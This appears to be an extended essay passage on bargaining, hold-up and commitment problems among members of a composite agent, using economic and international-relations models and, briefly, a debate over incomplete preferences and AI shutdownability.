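Williamson traces hold-up to two features of the parties. They cannot foresee and describe everything that might happen, so their contracts have gaps, and some of them will exploit those gaps. He calls this opportunism. Without it, he argues, a general promise to share information and cooperate would be enough. Members of a composite agent might keep such a promise despite their different goals, so different goals alone do not make hold-up likely.

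A member must also foresee hold-up to guard against it. A simple drive that could not predict the later bargain would contribute everything asked of it. The expansion would then go ahead at full size, and the drive would do badly in the bargain.

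## Why might the expansion itself change who gets what later?

Hold-up requires a contribution that a member cannot take back, but even a member that contributes nothing may have a reason to refuse an expansion, because the new resources could make another member stronger. Suppose a brother and sister run a farm together and share its income equally, since neither could manage alone. They can get the neighbouring fields for free. Those fields would let the sister run the whole farm alone, using machines that only she can operate. She may sincerely promise to keep sharing equally, but once she no longer needs her brother, he can rely only on her goodwill.

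*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) distinguishes this from the standard hold-up problem. In hold-up, someone else may later decide how to divide the return on an investment, but the investment does not affect who decides or what they want. On the farm, the expansion itself changes who can dictate the terms.

The earlier example in which A and B redivided all 20 units took A's weakness as given. Suppose instead that A and B start as equals, with 5 units each, but that the expansion would add 10 units that strengthen B, reducing A's bargaining power from 50 to 20 per cent.

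### Why members may reject the larger gain

Economists often separate how much a group can gain from who gets it. The group picks the plan that yields the most, then shares the proceeds through side payments. Rajan and Zingales argue that the two questions cannot be separated when contracts only partly cover a relationship. They apply this argument to unsigned peace treaties, inefficient regulations that nobody changes and wasted investment opportunities. They rule out hidden information as the reason the parties fail to agree, because the parties are in close contact.

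Suppose A and B can choose between two expansions. The larger adds 10 units and cuts A's power to 20 per cent, while the smaller adds 6 units and leaves A and B with equal power.

| Expansion | Total stock | A's holdings | B's holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Smaller | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Larger | 20 | 4 | 16 |

A vetoes the larger expansion, so they settle for the smaller one and forgo 4 units. Both would do better with the larger expansion if B gave A 9 units and kept 11. But the larger expansion would make B strong enough to keep 16, so A has no reason to believe a promise of 9.

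A party with poor opportunities to produce anything, the hardest case for Rajan and Zingales, might block a gain. In an invented example, a grower and a watchman share an orchard's harvest of 10 units equally, because thieves would take the fruit if nobody kept watch. A wall would raise the harvest to 14 units but make the watchman unnecessary, and his share would fall to 20 per cent, leaving him with 2.8 units instead of 5. He has no better use for his time, so he blocks the wall. If he could earn 3 units elsewhere once he no longer had to keep watch, he would end up with 5.8 and agree.

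The member that blocks an expansion may be the strongest one. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Daron Acemoglu (2003) asks why governments choose policies that make their countries poorer when everyone could gain from a better bargain. He answers that no outside authority can hold the powerful to their promises. For example, a ruler might allow industry to grow in return for a pension, but if he loses power because of that growth, his successors need not pay it.

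*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) describes elites that block new technology because it would make them easier to replace. Blocking is most likely when an elite faces little competition but its power is still under threat, since elites with secure power have little to fear from change and those facing strong competition may lose power if they block it. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why landed aristocracies in Russia and Austria-Hungary obstructed industrialisation in the nineteenth century, while Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised. A dominant member of a composite agent might likewise veto an expansion that would make the others richer but end its dominance.

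### How large must the shift in power be?

Powell gives a general condition under which a shift in power prevents agreement. In the model, two parties divide a pie of size 1 each period. They can agree on today's division but cannot bind themselves to future ones. Either party can use force to secure a share of all future pies, but this destroys part of their value. Party 1 is about to become stronger.

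Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit received next period. All the pies together are then worth V = 1/(1 − δ). Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what each party could secure by using force in period t. To keep the peace, party 1 must offer party 2 at least M₂(t). It can hand over the whole of today's pie, which is worth 1. For the future it can credibly promise at most V − M₁(t+1), because next period it could secure M₁(t+1) by force and would not accept less. Party 2 therefore uses force now if

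M₂(t) > 1 + δ[V − M₁(t+1)]

Since 1 + δV equals V, this can be rearranged as

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > V − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is the growth in party 1's power over one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the value the parties preserve by not using force. Agreement fails if the growth in power exceeds the surplus.

For example, let δ be 0.9, so that V is 10, and let force destroy a fifth of the total. Party 1 has a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight today, so it could secure 2.4 by force and party 2 could secure 5.6, which leaves a surplus of 2. If party 1's chance of winning will rise to 50 per cent next period, its power grows by 1.2. This is less than the surplus, so party 1 can still offer party 2 enough to prevent a fight. If the chance will rise to 80 per cent, its power grows by 3.36, which is more than the surplus. The most party 1 can offer today is then 4.24,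 so party 2 fights for its 5.6. Both parties know all of these figures, so the failure does not come from a misunderstanding.

James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes several situations in which states fight because they cannot trust each other's promises. A state may attack a growing rival while it still can, or strike first because the first attacker has an advantage. It may also refuse to concede territory that would make the other side stronger, such as the Golan Heights. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power can explain all of these. Even passing up a first strike shifts power, because the opponent can then strike first.

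An expansion most resembles the dispute over strategic territory, because the agreement itself shifts power. In A and B's case, the members can use a veto instead of force. Each can secure its 5 units by refusing, and the surplus is the 10 new units that a veto would forgo. After the expansion, B could secure 16 of the 20 units, so its power would grow by 11, which is more than the surplus. A would be left with 4 units, so it vetoes. If B could secure only 14, its power would grow by 9 and A would end up with 6 units. A member therefore has reason to refuse only if another's power would grow by more than the whole joint gain.

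Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this account of war is incomplete because it does not specify how fighting resolves the problem that caused it. The objection has less force against a veto, because without the expansion power does not shift and A and B remain equals. It would matter more if B could grow stronger without A's consent, since by vetoing, A would then give up the new units and be protected only for a while.

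Powell also applies the idea to two factions within one state, which makes the state a composite agent. A faction in power may choose a costly war because winning would help it stay in power. Suppose that a peaceful settlement would leave the state with 60 units. A war would have a 60 per cent chance of victory, which would leave the state with 90 units, while defeat would leave it with nothing, so war is worth 54 on average. Whichever faction holds power afterwards takes 80 per cent of the units and leaves the other faction 20 per cent. The governing faction has a 40 per cent chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. It can expect about 26 units from the settlement and 40 from the war, so it chooses war. The other faction can expect about 34 from the settlement and 14 from the war. It would rather let its rival have 40 of the 60 units than go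 to war, but it cannot commit itself to doing so once it holds power.

In this model, the governing faction decides alone. Under the unanimity rule, the other faction could veto the war, but the governing faction could also veto the settlement.

A member may also refuse because defending its share would use up too much of it. Powell notes that many models of war ignore the cost of arming. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. Suppose that A could keep 30 per cent of the 20 units, or 6 units, only by spending 1.5 units on guarding its share. A would be left with 4.5 units, so it would refuse.

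### When nobody knows who will gain

In Fernandez and Rodrik's first example of 100 voters, a majority rejects a reform that 60 people would support once it was in place. The 60 winners gain 12 units in total and the 40 losers lose 8, so the winners could compensate the losers in full and keep 4 units. Fernandez and Rodrik warn that a promise to do this may not last, because the majority after the reform has an incentive to break it. In the example, the reform itself creates this majority, since only 40 people know before the vote that they will gain, but 60 have a reason to cancel the payments afterwards.

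The example depends on majority rule. Fernandez and Rodrik expect similar results under some other procedures, as long as people who feel strongly about a reform have some difficulty turning that into influence over the decision. Under the unanimity rule, the size of each group doesn't matter. Anyone who expects to lose can block the reform, so it can pass only if all of these people receive compensation.

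Under unanimity, whether promised compensation lasts depends on what happens when the members disagree. If the payments continue until everyone agrees to stop them, any loser can keep them going, but if each year's payment needs fresh consent, any winner can end them.

Unanimity also removes one of the reasons Fernandez and Rodrik give for why people reject reforms. In a version of their model with two votes, people may oppose a reform they would welcome if it were permanent, because they expect a later majority to repeal it. Suppose retraining costs a worker 3 units and adds 2 to her income each year. Retraining is then worthwhile only if the reform lasts at least two years. Under unanimity, the winners could veto a repeal, so workers can count on the two years.

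A 2004 comment in the *American Economic Review* on Fernandez and Rodrik's article argues that a reform can also create its own support. The reform gives people a reason to move into the activities it benefits, and those who move will then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known how it would affect them. Something similar might happen inside a composite agent if members adapt their projects to the new resources. This could make an expansion last, but it would not persuade a member that has not yet adapted and expects to lose.

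### Paying the weaker member in advance

If B cannot make a credible promise about the future, it could compensate A before the expansion. The compensation must be something that A can use up before the later bargain. If A stored it, the members would redivide it with everything else, and A would still end up with 20 per cent of 20 units.

Suppose that A receives t units and uses them up, which leaves 20 − t units to divide later. A agrees if

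t + 0.2(20 − t) ≥ 5

so t must be at least 1.25. With a payment of exactly 1.25, A gets 3.75 units in the later division, for a total of 5. B gets the other 15, three times what it has now. B should be happy to pay, but it may be unable to. If only 1 of its 5 units is in a form that A can use, A would end up with 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8 units and refuse. B could offer the missing quarter of a unit out of the new resources, but A would have to trust B to hand it over when B is the stronger of the two. Powell's condition contains the same limit, because the rising party can pay no more than today's pie in advance.

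The weaker A will become, the larger the payment must be. If A's later power were 10 per cent, it would need about 3.3 units in advance, and if it lost all its power, it would need all 5 of the units that B holds. An outside lender could help B pay if the lender could be repaid from the new units before the members divided them.

An advance transfer also lets A cheat. Suppose B transfers 1.25 of its units to A, and A then vetoes the expansion. If the members keep what they hold, A receives 6.25 units in total, more than the 5 it would get by agreeing. A's consent must therefore be final by the time it receives the transfer, although the new resources can arrive later.

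The would-be composer from the discussion of hold-up could do this by signing the contract for the well-paid job now, starting in a year's time and spending the year composing. The part of him that wants to sail cannot take that year back, whatever it later does with the money. But he needs enough savings to live on for the year. A promise of time to compose after he retires is no substitute, because sailing may have taken over his life by then.

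Payment in advance could also get Fernandez and Rodrik's reform passed under the unanimity rule. The 60 people who are unsure of their prospects expect to lose 4 units between them. The 40 sure winners expect to gain 8, so they could pay those 4 units before the vote and keep the other 4. Repaying the actual losers in full afterwards would cost twice as much, because the advance payment only has to cover the average loss across the 60. After the reform, though, 40 of the 60 would still be worse off than before, by about 0.13 each, so all 60 would agree only if they were willing to take that risk.

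### Expanding in small steps

Expanding gradually, so that no single step shifts much power, might also help. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies a similar process between two states that share a territory. In each period, state 1 announces a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. State 2's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, so each concession it makes weakens it in the next period.

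Fearon shows that war does not occur if the territory is infinitely divisible, the chance of winning changes continuously with the territory held, and neither state likes risk for its own sake. State 1 can then always find a demand small enough that state 2 would rather accept it than fight, even though state 2 faces a long series of further demands.

Suppose that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that the discount factor is 0.9 and that the whole territory yields 1 unit per period. If a war would reduce state 2's total payoff by 2 units, then by Fearon's formula state 1 can take another 2 per cent of the territory in each period. If the states start with half the territory each, state 2 disappears after 25 periods. If territory had no effect on power, state 1 would take 20 per cent at once and then stop.

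If small changes in territory have little effect on the chance of winning, most starting points lead to a stable and roughly equal division. But if they have a large effect, the state that starts out larger eventually absorbs all or nearly all of the smaller one.

In this model, small steps therefore prevent war but do not protect the weaker state. State 2 accepts each loss because war would leave it even worse off. A member with a veto, by contrast, loses only its share of a step's gain by refusing that step. Dividing an expansion into smaller steps reduces the shift in power at each step, but also the gain.

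For A and B, suppose the 10 new units arrive one at a time. Each unit lowers A's power by 3 percentage points, and the members redivide everything after each arrival.

| New units so far | Total stock | A's power | A's holdings | B's holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 13 | 41% | 5.33 | 7.67 |
| 4 | 14 | 38% | 5.32 | 8.68 |
| 7 | 17 | 29% | 4.93 | 12.07 |
| 10 | 20 | 20% | 4.00 | 16.00 |

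A gains from each of the first three steps but would lose slightly from the fourth, so it stops the expansion at 13 units. This fits Fearon's conjecture, in a footnote, that if both states had to agree to any change, a division neither would fight over would last, because the state that stood to lose could veto a new one. Gradual expansion secures 3 of the 10 units, whereas a single vote on all 10 would have secured none.

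Small steps can do more if B also pays A before each of the remaining seven steps for what A is about to lose. No payment would have to exceed half a unit, and the total would be less than 2 units. B could manage this even with only 1 usable unit at the start, provided it could pay with some of the new units as they arrived. Paying step by step would also reduce how much B could lose if A took a payment and then refused.

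None of this is possible if the new resources can only be acquired whole. A and B cannot buy a tenth of a house, or a tenth of a rival firm that is for sale only as a whole, so A has to compare the 4 units it would end up with to the 5 it has.

Indivisibility can also lead to war in Fearon's model, even when the pieces are small. Suppose that one state would rather fight than live with the present division forever, and that a second state can satisfy it only by giving up a whole piece of territory. If the second state cares enough about the future, it will fight rather than give up even a very small piece, because it suffers the damage of a war once but the loss of power lasts. Under these conditions both a rough balance of power and an extreme imbalance are peaceful, while a moderate imbalance leads to war.

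Powell argues that indivisibility is never the real obstacle, because two states that both want an indivisible territory could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war. Both would be better off on average, since they would avoid the destruction, but the loser may refuse to accept the result. A and B could likewise toss a coin for the house. But if living in the house makes the occupant stronger, and B moves in first, A would have to rely on B to leave if B lost the toss.

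Power can also shift suddenly when resources arrive gradually. Fearon's examples are rivers and mountain ranges, where a little territory on the far side may bring a large military advantage. In a composite agent, the shift might come from a voting threshold or from control of a shared bank account. Suppose A and B stay equal for the first three new units and hold 6.5 each, but the fourth would cut A's power to 20 per cent, leaving A with only 2.8 of the 14 units. To win A's consent, B would have to give A more than 4.6 units in advance, which is most of what B has.

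Fearon and Powell disagree about how large a jump in a state's chance of winning must be to cause war. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump is enough if the state that would gain from it is dissatisfied and both states care enough about the future. Powell replies that this is because the model treats war as a one-time loss, which becomes negligible next to an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of them. He finds jumps of that size less plausible.

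A veto does no such lasting harm to A and B, beyond the units they forgo. If they foresee the jump and B cannot make the payment, they can stop after the third unit and each keep the 6.5 units they have by then.

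## Does a binding settlement in advance restore unanimity?

In the earlier example, A vetoed the larger expansion because it expected to get only 4 of the 20 units and could not rely on B's promise of 9. An advance settlement, in which the members agree on the future division before they expand, would remove this problem if it were binding. A would get 9 units and B would keep 11, so both would vote for the expansion.

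### When an acceptable settlement exists

Each member now holds 5 units, so both gain from any binding settlement that gives A more than 5 and fewer than 15 of the 20 units, or between 25 and 75 per cent. The same reasoning works for any number of members. Suppose that member i now holds Hᵢ, that all n members together hold ΣH, and that the composite agent will have T units left after paying for the expansion. If T is larger than ΣH, each member can get back what it holds now, and the members can split the rest. With an even split, member i gets

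Hᵢ + (T − ΣH)/n

For A and B this comes to 5 + (20 − 10)/2, or 10 units each. In the example where each had to contribute 4 units to obtain 10 new ones, T is 12 and each would get 6.

Economists trace this kind of argument to Ronald Coase's 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost*. If bargaining costs nothing and agreements hold, people will find an arrangement that captures every joint gain, whatever rights each has at the start. Those rights affect only how the gains are divided. Without a veto, A would have to accept the expansion and its 4 units, whereas with a veto and a binding settlement, the expansion would still go ahead and A might get 10.

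The argument also assumes that the members can divide the gain freely. The modeller and the archivist who share a server can't always do this. Extra processing power would let the server run twelve tasks instead of eight, but only if all twelve were the modeller's, and it is useless to the modeller if the archivist keeps its present four. A settlement could still work if the modeller could compensate the archivist in another way, such as with money.

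A binding settlement must leave each member with at least what it has now, after its contribution. Knowing the division in advance isn't enough. If the rule gave A 20 per cent of a stock of 20 units, A would still refuse, because it would certainly get 4 units, fewer than the 5 it has now. A larger fixed percentage may not solve this if nobody knows how large the gain will be. With 30 per cent, A would get 6 units out of 20, but only 4.2 if the expansion brought the stock to 14. Guaranteeing each member at least 5 units avoids this problem as long as the stock doesn't fall below 10. A then has no reason to fear a loss, however small its share of the rest.

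### Can members contract away their vetoes?

The committee members in *Why Subagents?* veto each change that would hurt them and never make a settlement. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), Wentworth withdraws part of that account and credits Nate Soares with changing his mind. The earlier account covered only direct trades and left out the possibility that members might sign contracts with each other.

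The new example has two members, John and David, who share a pizza and rank the toppings differently.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

From time to time, someone offers to swap John and David's pizza for one with a random topping. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. If those two offers arrive in that order, John and David stay with mushroom, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

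Wentworth and Lorell therefore propose a contract. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. This could still be a bad deal for one of them if one kind of swap is offered much more often than the other. To correct for that, Wentworth and Lorell let chance decide whether each member must give up his veto, with probabilities chosen so that anchovy pizzas turn up as often as before. On average, the only change is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni.

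Suppose that John and David share 100 lunches, 50 with mushroom pizza and 50 with anchovy. They are offered a switch to anchovy at 10 of the mushroom lunches and a switch to pepperoni at 40 of the anchovy lunches. Under the contract, John gives up his veto for certain, while David has a one in four chance of giving up his, decided by a single draw at the signing.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
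|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 50 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 150 |
| Contract, if David keeps his veto | 40 | 60 | 0 | 220 | 140 |
| Contract, if David gives up his veto | 40 | 20 | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Contract, on average before the draw | 40 | 50 | 10 | 210 | 160 |

Both gain 10 on average, so both have reason to sign. But whichever way the draw goes, one of them will then be worse off than if they had both kept their vetoes, and he will want his veto back. The contract is therefore useful only if it binds him, and whether anything inside one agent could do that is a separate question.

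Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever the group prefers one option to another and can rank neither against some third option. Members therefore have a reason to keep contracting until no such gaps remain in the group's ranking. A single utility function can then describe what the group does.

Such a group would fill the gap in the simple argument for expansion, because it would use new resources according to a standard its members had already fixed. But a member could still lose from a particular expansion. Suppose the modeller and the archivist agree that the server should always run as many tasks as possible. Extra processing power would then leave the archivist with no tasks, while extra memory would give it twelve and the modeller none. If the two upgrades are equally likely, each user can expect an average of six tasks instead of four. Both would sign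 the agreement before they knew which upgrade was coming, and one of them would regret it afterwards. The members would therefore agree unanimously to the contract, but not to each expansion under it.

The argument shows that better contracts exist, but not which of them the members will choose. In the pizza example, both John and David gain if the probability that David gives up his veto is between one in eight and one in two. David wants it close to one in eight, while John wants it close to one in two. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this leaves a bargaining problem, and that the group could miss the available gains if there is "some kind of bargaining breakdown". They also assume that the members agree about which offers are likely. If the members disagree, there may be no probability that suits both, although bets or insurance might help.

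Wentworth and Lorell were responding to the philosopher Elliott Thornley. *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked, so that people can shut them down. Wentworth and Lorell infer that either incomplete preferences cannot ensure that people can shut agents down, or someone must find a way around their argument.

Thornley replied that the argument depends on a myopic veto rule, by which the agent compares each offer only with what it has now. An agent that looks ahead could reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on all its utility functions and better on at least one. Such an agent would not stay with mushroom if it knew it could swap to anchovy and then to pepperoni, so it could avoid the waste without ranking every option. A myopic agent would miss the pepperoni, but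 it wouldn't know it had missed anything, so it would have no reason to change. Wentworth answered that a farsighted agent may still not know which offers will come. Thornley thinks it can allow for this by weighting the possible offers by their probabilities.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) supports Thornley with formal proofs. Under Petersen's rule, an agent chooses among its acceptable plans and avoids any that is worse than another plan it could have followed. He proves that this agent never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it can foresee. He also argues that some options remain unranked however many choices the agent faces. Wentworth objected in the comments that, once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete, so the rule only moves the ranking to the start.

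The dispute is about whether an agent as a whole can avoid waste, but unanimity depends on how each member fares. Thornley's rule keeps the pair from ending up with mushroom but lets them stop at anchovy, because pepperoni would be worse for David. John would then get 1 instead of the 2 he had. If the pair were equally likely to stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, he would get 2 on average, the same as he had, so he would have no reason to allow the first swap. Members who hold vetoes would still have to settle where to stop.

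### Why a lasting settlement can take longer to reach

An advance settlement moves the quarrel over shares to before the expansion. Within the range of divisions that A and B would both accept, 10 units could go to either of them, and each unit one gets is a unit less for the other. They go without the new resources until they agree, whereas if they quarreled after the expansion, they would already have them.

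A more durable settlement may make this quarrel longer. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that must choose between two deals before they can start cooperating. Both states prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out until one gives in, and afterwards each is tempted to cheat. Fearon agrees with earlier political scientists that a deal is easier to enforce when states care more about the future, because the threat of retaliation then deters cheating. But he shows that caring more about the future can also make states hold out longer for the deal they prefer.

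To apply this to A and B, suppose their units are yearly income and they are considering only two settlements. One gives A 12 units a year and B 8, and the other gives A 8 and B 12. Until one of them gives in, each gets only 5 a year.

A member that holds out for another year gets 3 units less than the 8 it could have had by giving in. If the other member gives in first, it gets 12 units a year instead of 8. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, those 4 extra units a year are worth 40 today. Holding out and giving in are then equally attractive if the other member gives in at a rate of 7.5 per cent a year, since 7.5 per cent of 40 is 3. If both members give in at this rate, the average wait is almost seven years. If they care more about the future and the discount rate is 5 per cent, the extra units are worth 80 and the average wait is more than thirteen years.

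In this equilibrium, each member expects no more than the 8 units a year it would get by giving in at once. Together they therefore get the equivalent of 16 units a year instead of 20, so the delay uses up 40 per cent of the joint gain. The model also has quicker equilibria, including some in which one side gives in immediately.

Fearon finds that the parties tend to agree sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only for a limited time. This suggests that A and B could agree sooner by settling only the first year's division. But they would then have to bargain again with the new resources already in place, when B might be strong enough to keep 16 units. A lasting settlement protects A from this, but it also gives both of them more to fight over.

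The result depends heavily on there being only two possible deals. A and B could take 10 units each, and in standard models where the parties know everything about each other and can propose any division, they agree at once. Fearon says that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when they can propose any division but don't know each other's position. In some of these models a longer future leads to longer delays, while in others agreement is almost immediate. A long stand-off is most plausible when something rules out a compromise, such as when a composite agent has to adopt one member's plan or another's.

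Fearon also reviews case studies of treaty negotiations and finds that states often failed to cooperate because they could not agree on terms, while fear of cheating by the other side seemed less important. He warns, though, that states are unlikely to begin serious negotiations unless they already expect a deal to hold, so the observable cases may make enforcement look easier than it is.

### When members know different things

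A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* doubted that members could always contract to complete their preferences, even if contracts were free. The objection rests on a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. The theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them, and who cannot be sure in advance that a trade would be worthwhile. If both are free to walk away, each may lie, and no outsider adds money, then in general no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

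Suppose an expansion would cost member A either 0 or 8 units and benefit member B by either 2 or 10. All four combinations are equally likely, and each member knows only its own figure. The expansion is worthwhile unless the cost is 8 and the benefit is 2. B has to pay A for contributing, so A has a reason to exaggerate its cost and B has a reason to understate its benefit.

A contract that always gets the right decision must make honesty worthwhile for both.

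- If A's cost is 0, it could claim that the cost is 8. The expansion would then go ahead half the time, and A would receive at least 8 units each time on average, or 4 overall. An honest A with a cost of 0 must therefore expect at least 4.
- If B's benefit is 10, it could claim that the benefit is 2. It would then pay no more than 2 on average for an expansion worth 10 to it, again half the time. An honest B with a benefit of 10 must therefore also expect at least 4.

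A has the low cost half the time, and B has the high benefit half the time, so the contract must give each of them at least 2 units on average, or 4 in total. But the joint gains in the four cases are 10, 2, 2 and 0, an average of 3.5. No contract between the two can give both members enough to keep them honest, so they will sometimes miss an expansion that would have benefited both.

A and B could do better by signing a contract before A learned its cost or B learned its benefit. For example, they could commit to expanding whatever the figures turned out to be, with B paying A 5 units. A's cost averages 4 and B's benefit averages 6, so each would gain 1 on average. One of them might still lose a lot, and the contract would have to bind it even then.

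How much this problem affects a composite agent depends on what its members can hide from one another. Partners in a firm can easily misstate what an extra project would cost them. The theorem would not apply to the parts of a mind if they could inspect each other's goals directly. The reader who raised the objection considered contracts that reveal private information under agreed conditions, but expected them to be expensive.

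### Oil fields that firms could not agree to share

The American oil industry is a large-scale example of members failing to settle their shares. Several firms often hold leases above the same reservoir, and under the rule of capture, oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. Each firm therefore has an incentive to drill quickly, before its neighbours drain the oil. The rush wastes money on unnecessary wells and lowers the reservoir's pressure, which leaves much of the oil trapped. The firms can avoid this waste through unitisation, in which one firm operates the whole field and all of them share the net revenue by an agreed formula.

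Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, collect estimates of how much firms stood to gain from unitisation. A trade journal in the 1940s estimated that early unitisation would recover two to five times as much oil from some kinds of field as competing firms would. A later estimate put recovery at 44 per cent of the oil in fully unitised fields and 39 per cent in partly unitised ones. In the Slaughter field in west Texas, firms failed to agree on a single unit and eventually set up 28 smaller ones. They then spent about $156 million drilling 427 wells along the boundaries to stop oil from moving between the units, though production required none of these wells.

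Despite these gains, reservoir-wide units accounted for only 38 per cent of Oklahoma's oil production and 20 per cent of Texas's as late as 1975. Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, attribute this mainly to firms having different information about the value of their leases. Each firm learned about its own part of the reservoir by drilling there and had records the others could not check. In the Prentice field, also in west Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60 to 100 per cent, which helped delay a unit for nine years.

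It was important to get the shares right the first time. Libecap and Wiggins found no contracts that updated them later. Once a single operator had moved the wells and changed the flow of oil, nobody could tell how much each lease would have produced by itself. A firm that believed the others had undervalued its lease could therefore gain by delaying agreement until there was more evidence, if a larger share would be worth more than its part of the damage the delay did to the reservoir. Other firms could refuse simply to win concessions.

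Governments also differed in how much agreement they required and when firms had to reach it.

| Jurisdiction | When firms negotiated | Consent required |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | After they had developed the field | All parties |
| Oklahoma | After they had developed the field | 63 per cent, who could compel the rest |
| Federal land, including most of Wyoming | During exploration | Agreement reached before lease values were known |

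Wyoming had a much higher proportion of unitised production than Oklahoma, which had a higher proportion than Texas. One would expect this if unanimity makes agreement harder and early negotiation makes it easier. During exploration, no firm knew which formula would favour it, so the firms could concentrate on the joint gain. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these rules. Libecap and Wiggins attribute the rules to the political strength of small firms that profited from the lack of unitisation and opposed it in private negotiations and in politics.

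Some of the firms may also have had good reason to refuse. Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, argue that unitisation does not always increase the total surplus, because the contracts are incomplete. It may replace the race to drill with a tragedy of the anticommons, in which too many owners can block the use of a resource. On this view, firms that fail to agree have not always given up a joint gain.

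Experience with oil on federal land suggests that members of a composite agent should settle their shares before they learn who will benefit most. But oil firms that settle early know they are dividing oil revenue, whereas a composite agent may have to divide resources whose uses nobody can yet describe.

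## Can terms be written for gains nobody can yet describe?

An advance settlement protects a member only if its terms cover whatever the expansion brings. Such terms are hard to write because the composite agent may acquire something nobody foresaw, something useful to only one member, or something that loses its value when divided. A member may also contribute in a way that no enforcer can check, such as by searching hard or planning carefully, so a promise to reward the contribution is worth little.

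### Lists, percentages and procedures

In an invented example, a historian and a carpenter can buy the sealed contents of an old workshop for 8 units, splitting the cost equally. They expect to find one thing that will be worth 12 units to the carpenter and nothing to anyone else, though they can't say what it will be. Together they would gain 4 units. But the carpenter is the tougher bargainer, and if they don't agree on terms beforehand, she will pay the historian only 3 units for her share of the find. The historian would lose 1 unit, so she refuses to buy.

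They could try an itemised settlement, which assigns each thing on a list. The historian would get any papers, and the carpenter would get the lathe or the saws for a payment of 6 units. But if the workshop turns out to contain a machine for bending wood, which is not on the list, the carpenter offers 3 units, as before. A last line giving the carpenter everything else for 6 units would cover the machine, but she would then owe 6 units even if the workshop contained only scrap.

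The parties can agree on a fixed percentage without listing the possible gains. Suppose the carpenter and the historian agree to take half each. Half of the machine is useless to both of them, and half of the working week on it is useless to the historian. The carpenter could instead pay the historian half of the machine's value, which would be 6 units, but no enforcer can check what the machine is worth to the carpenter. If she claims that it is worth 5, she pays only 2.5.

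The carpenter and the historian could agree on a procedure for dividing future gains without listing or valuing them first. For example, they could toss a coin for first pick. If the carpenter wins, she takes the machine and pays the historian nothing. If the historian wins, she takes it and sells it to the carpenter for 3 units. The historian would therefore get back an average of 1.5 units for the 4 she put in, so she again refuses.

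In Richard Ngo's theory of coalitional agency, subagents bargain mainly over decision procedures, and they would face the same difficulty. A procedure that requires everyone's consent to each use brings back the late bargain, while one that lets a single member decide may leave the others with nothing. Many people accept this risk. *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* describes parties who write simple contracts and expect to renegotiate them once they know more, relying on reputation, repeated dealings and norms of reciprocity.

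### Settling payoffs instead of things

The historian and the carpenter know what the find will be worth to each of them, even though they can't describe it. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that this is often enough for a contract. They point out that economists who study incomplete contracts usually assume that the parties cannot describe the future in advance but can work out how likely they are to do well or badly in it. Such parties can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. Maskin and Tirole prove that, under fairly general conditions, this works as well as describing everything in advance, provided the parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate.

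In their simplest example, a buyer will need one particular good from a seller, but neither yet knows which. Suppose the right good will be worth 12 units to the buyer and any other good nothing. The two agree that the seller will name a good once the need is clear, and that the buyer will either take it and pay 12 or reject it and pay nothing. The buyer would reject the wrong good, so the seller names the right one. The whole gain then goes to the seller, but she can share it by paying the buyer something when they sign.

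Payoffs are harder to use when a party can lie about them, as the carpenter could about her machine. Maskin and Tirole assume that the other party knows the truth, even if no court does, and they let that party challenge a false report. Suppose the carpenter reports that the machine is worth 5 units. The historian can challenge her to choose between the machine and 6 units of money. If the report were true, she would take the money. But the machine is worth 12 to her, so she takes the machine, which exposes the lie.

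Whenever the historian challenges the carpenter's report, the carpenter must pay her a large fine, say 100 units. If the challenge fails, she must pay 200 units to an outsider, so she has no reason to challenge an honest report. The carpenter foresees this and tells the truth, so nobody pays a fine. Maskin and Tirole use the scheme to work out what rational parties could achieve, and do not suggest that anyone should adopt it.

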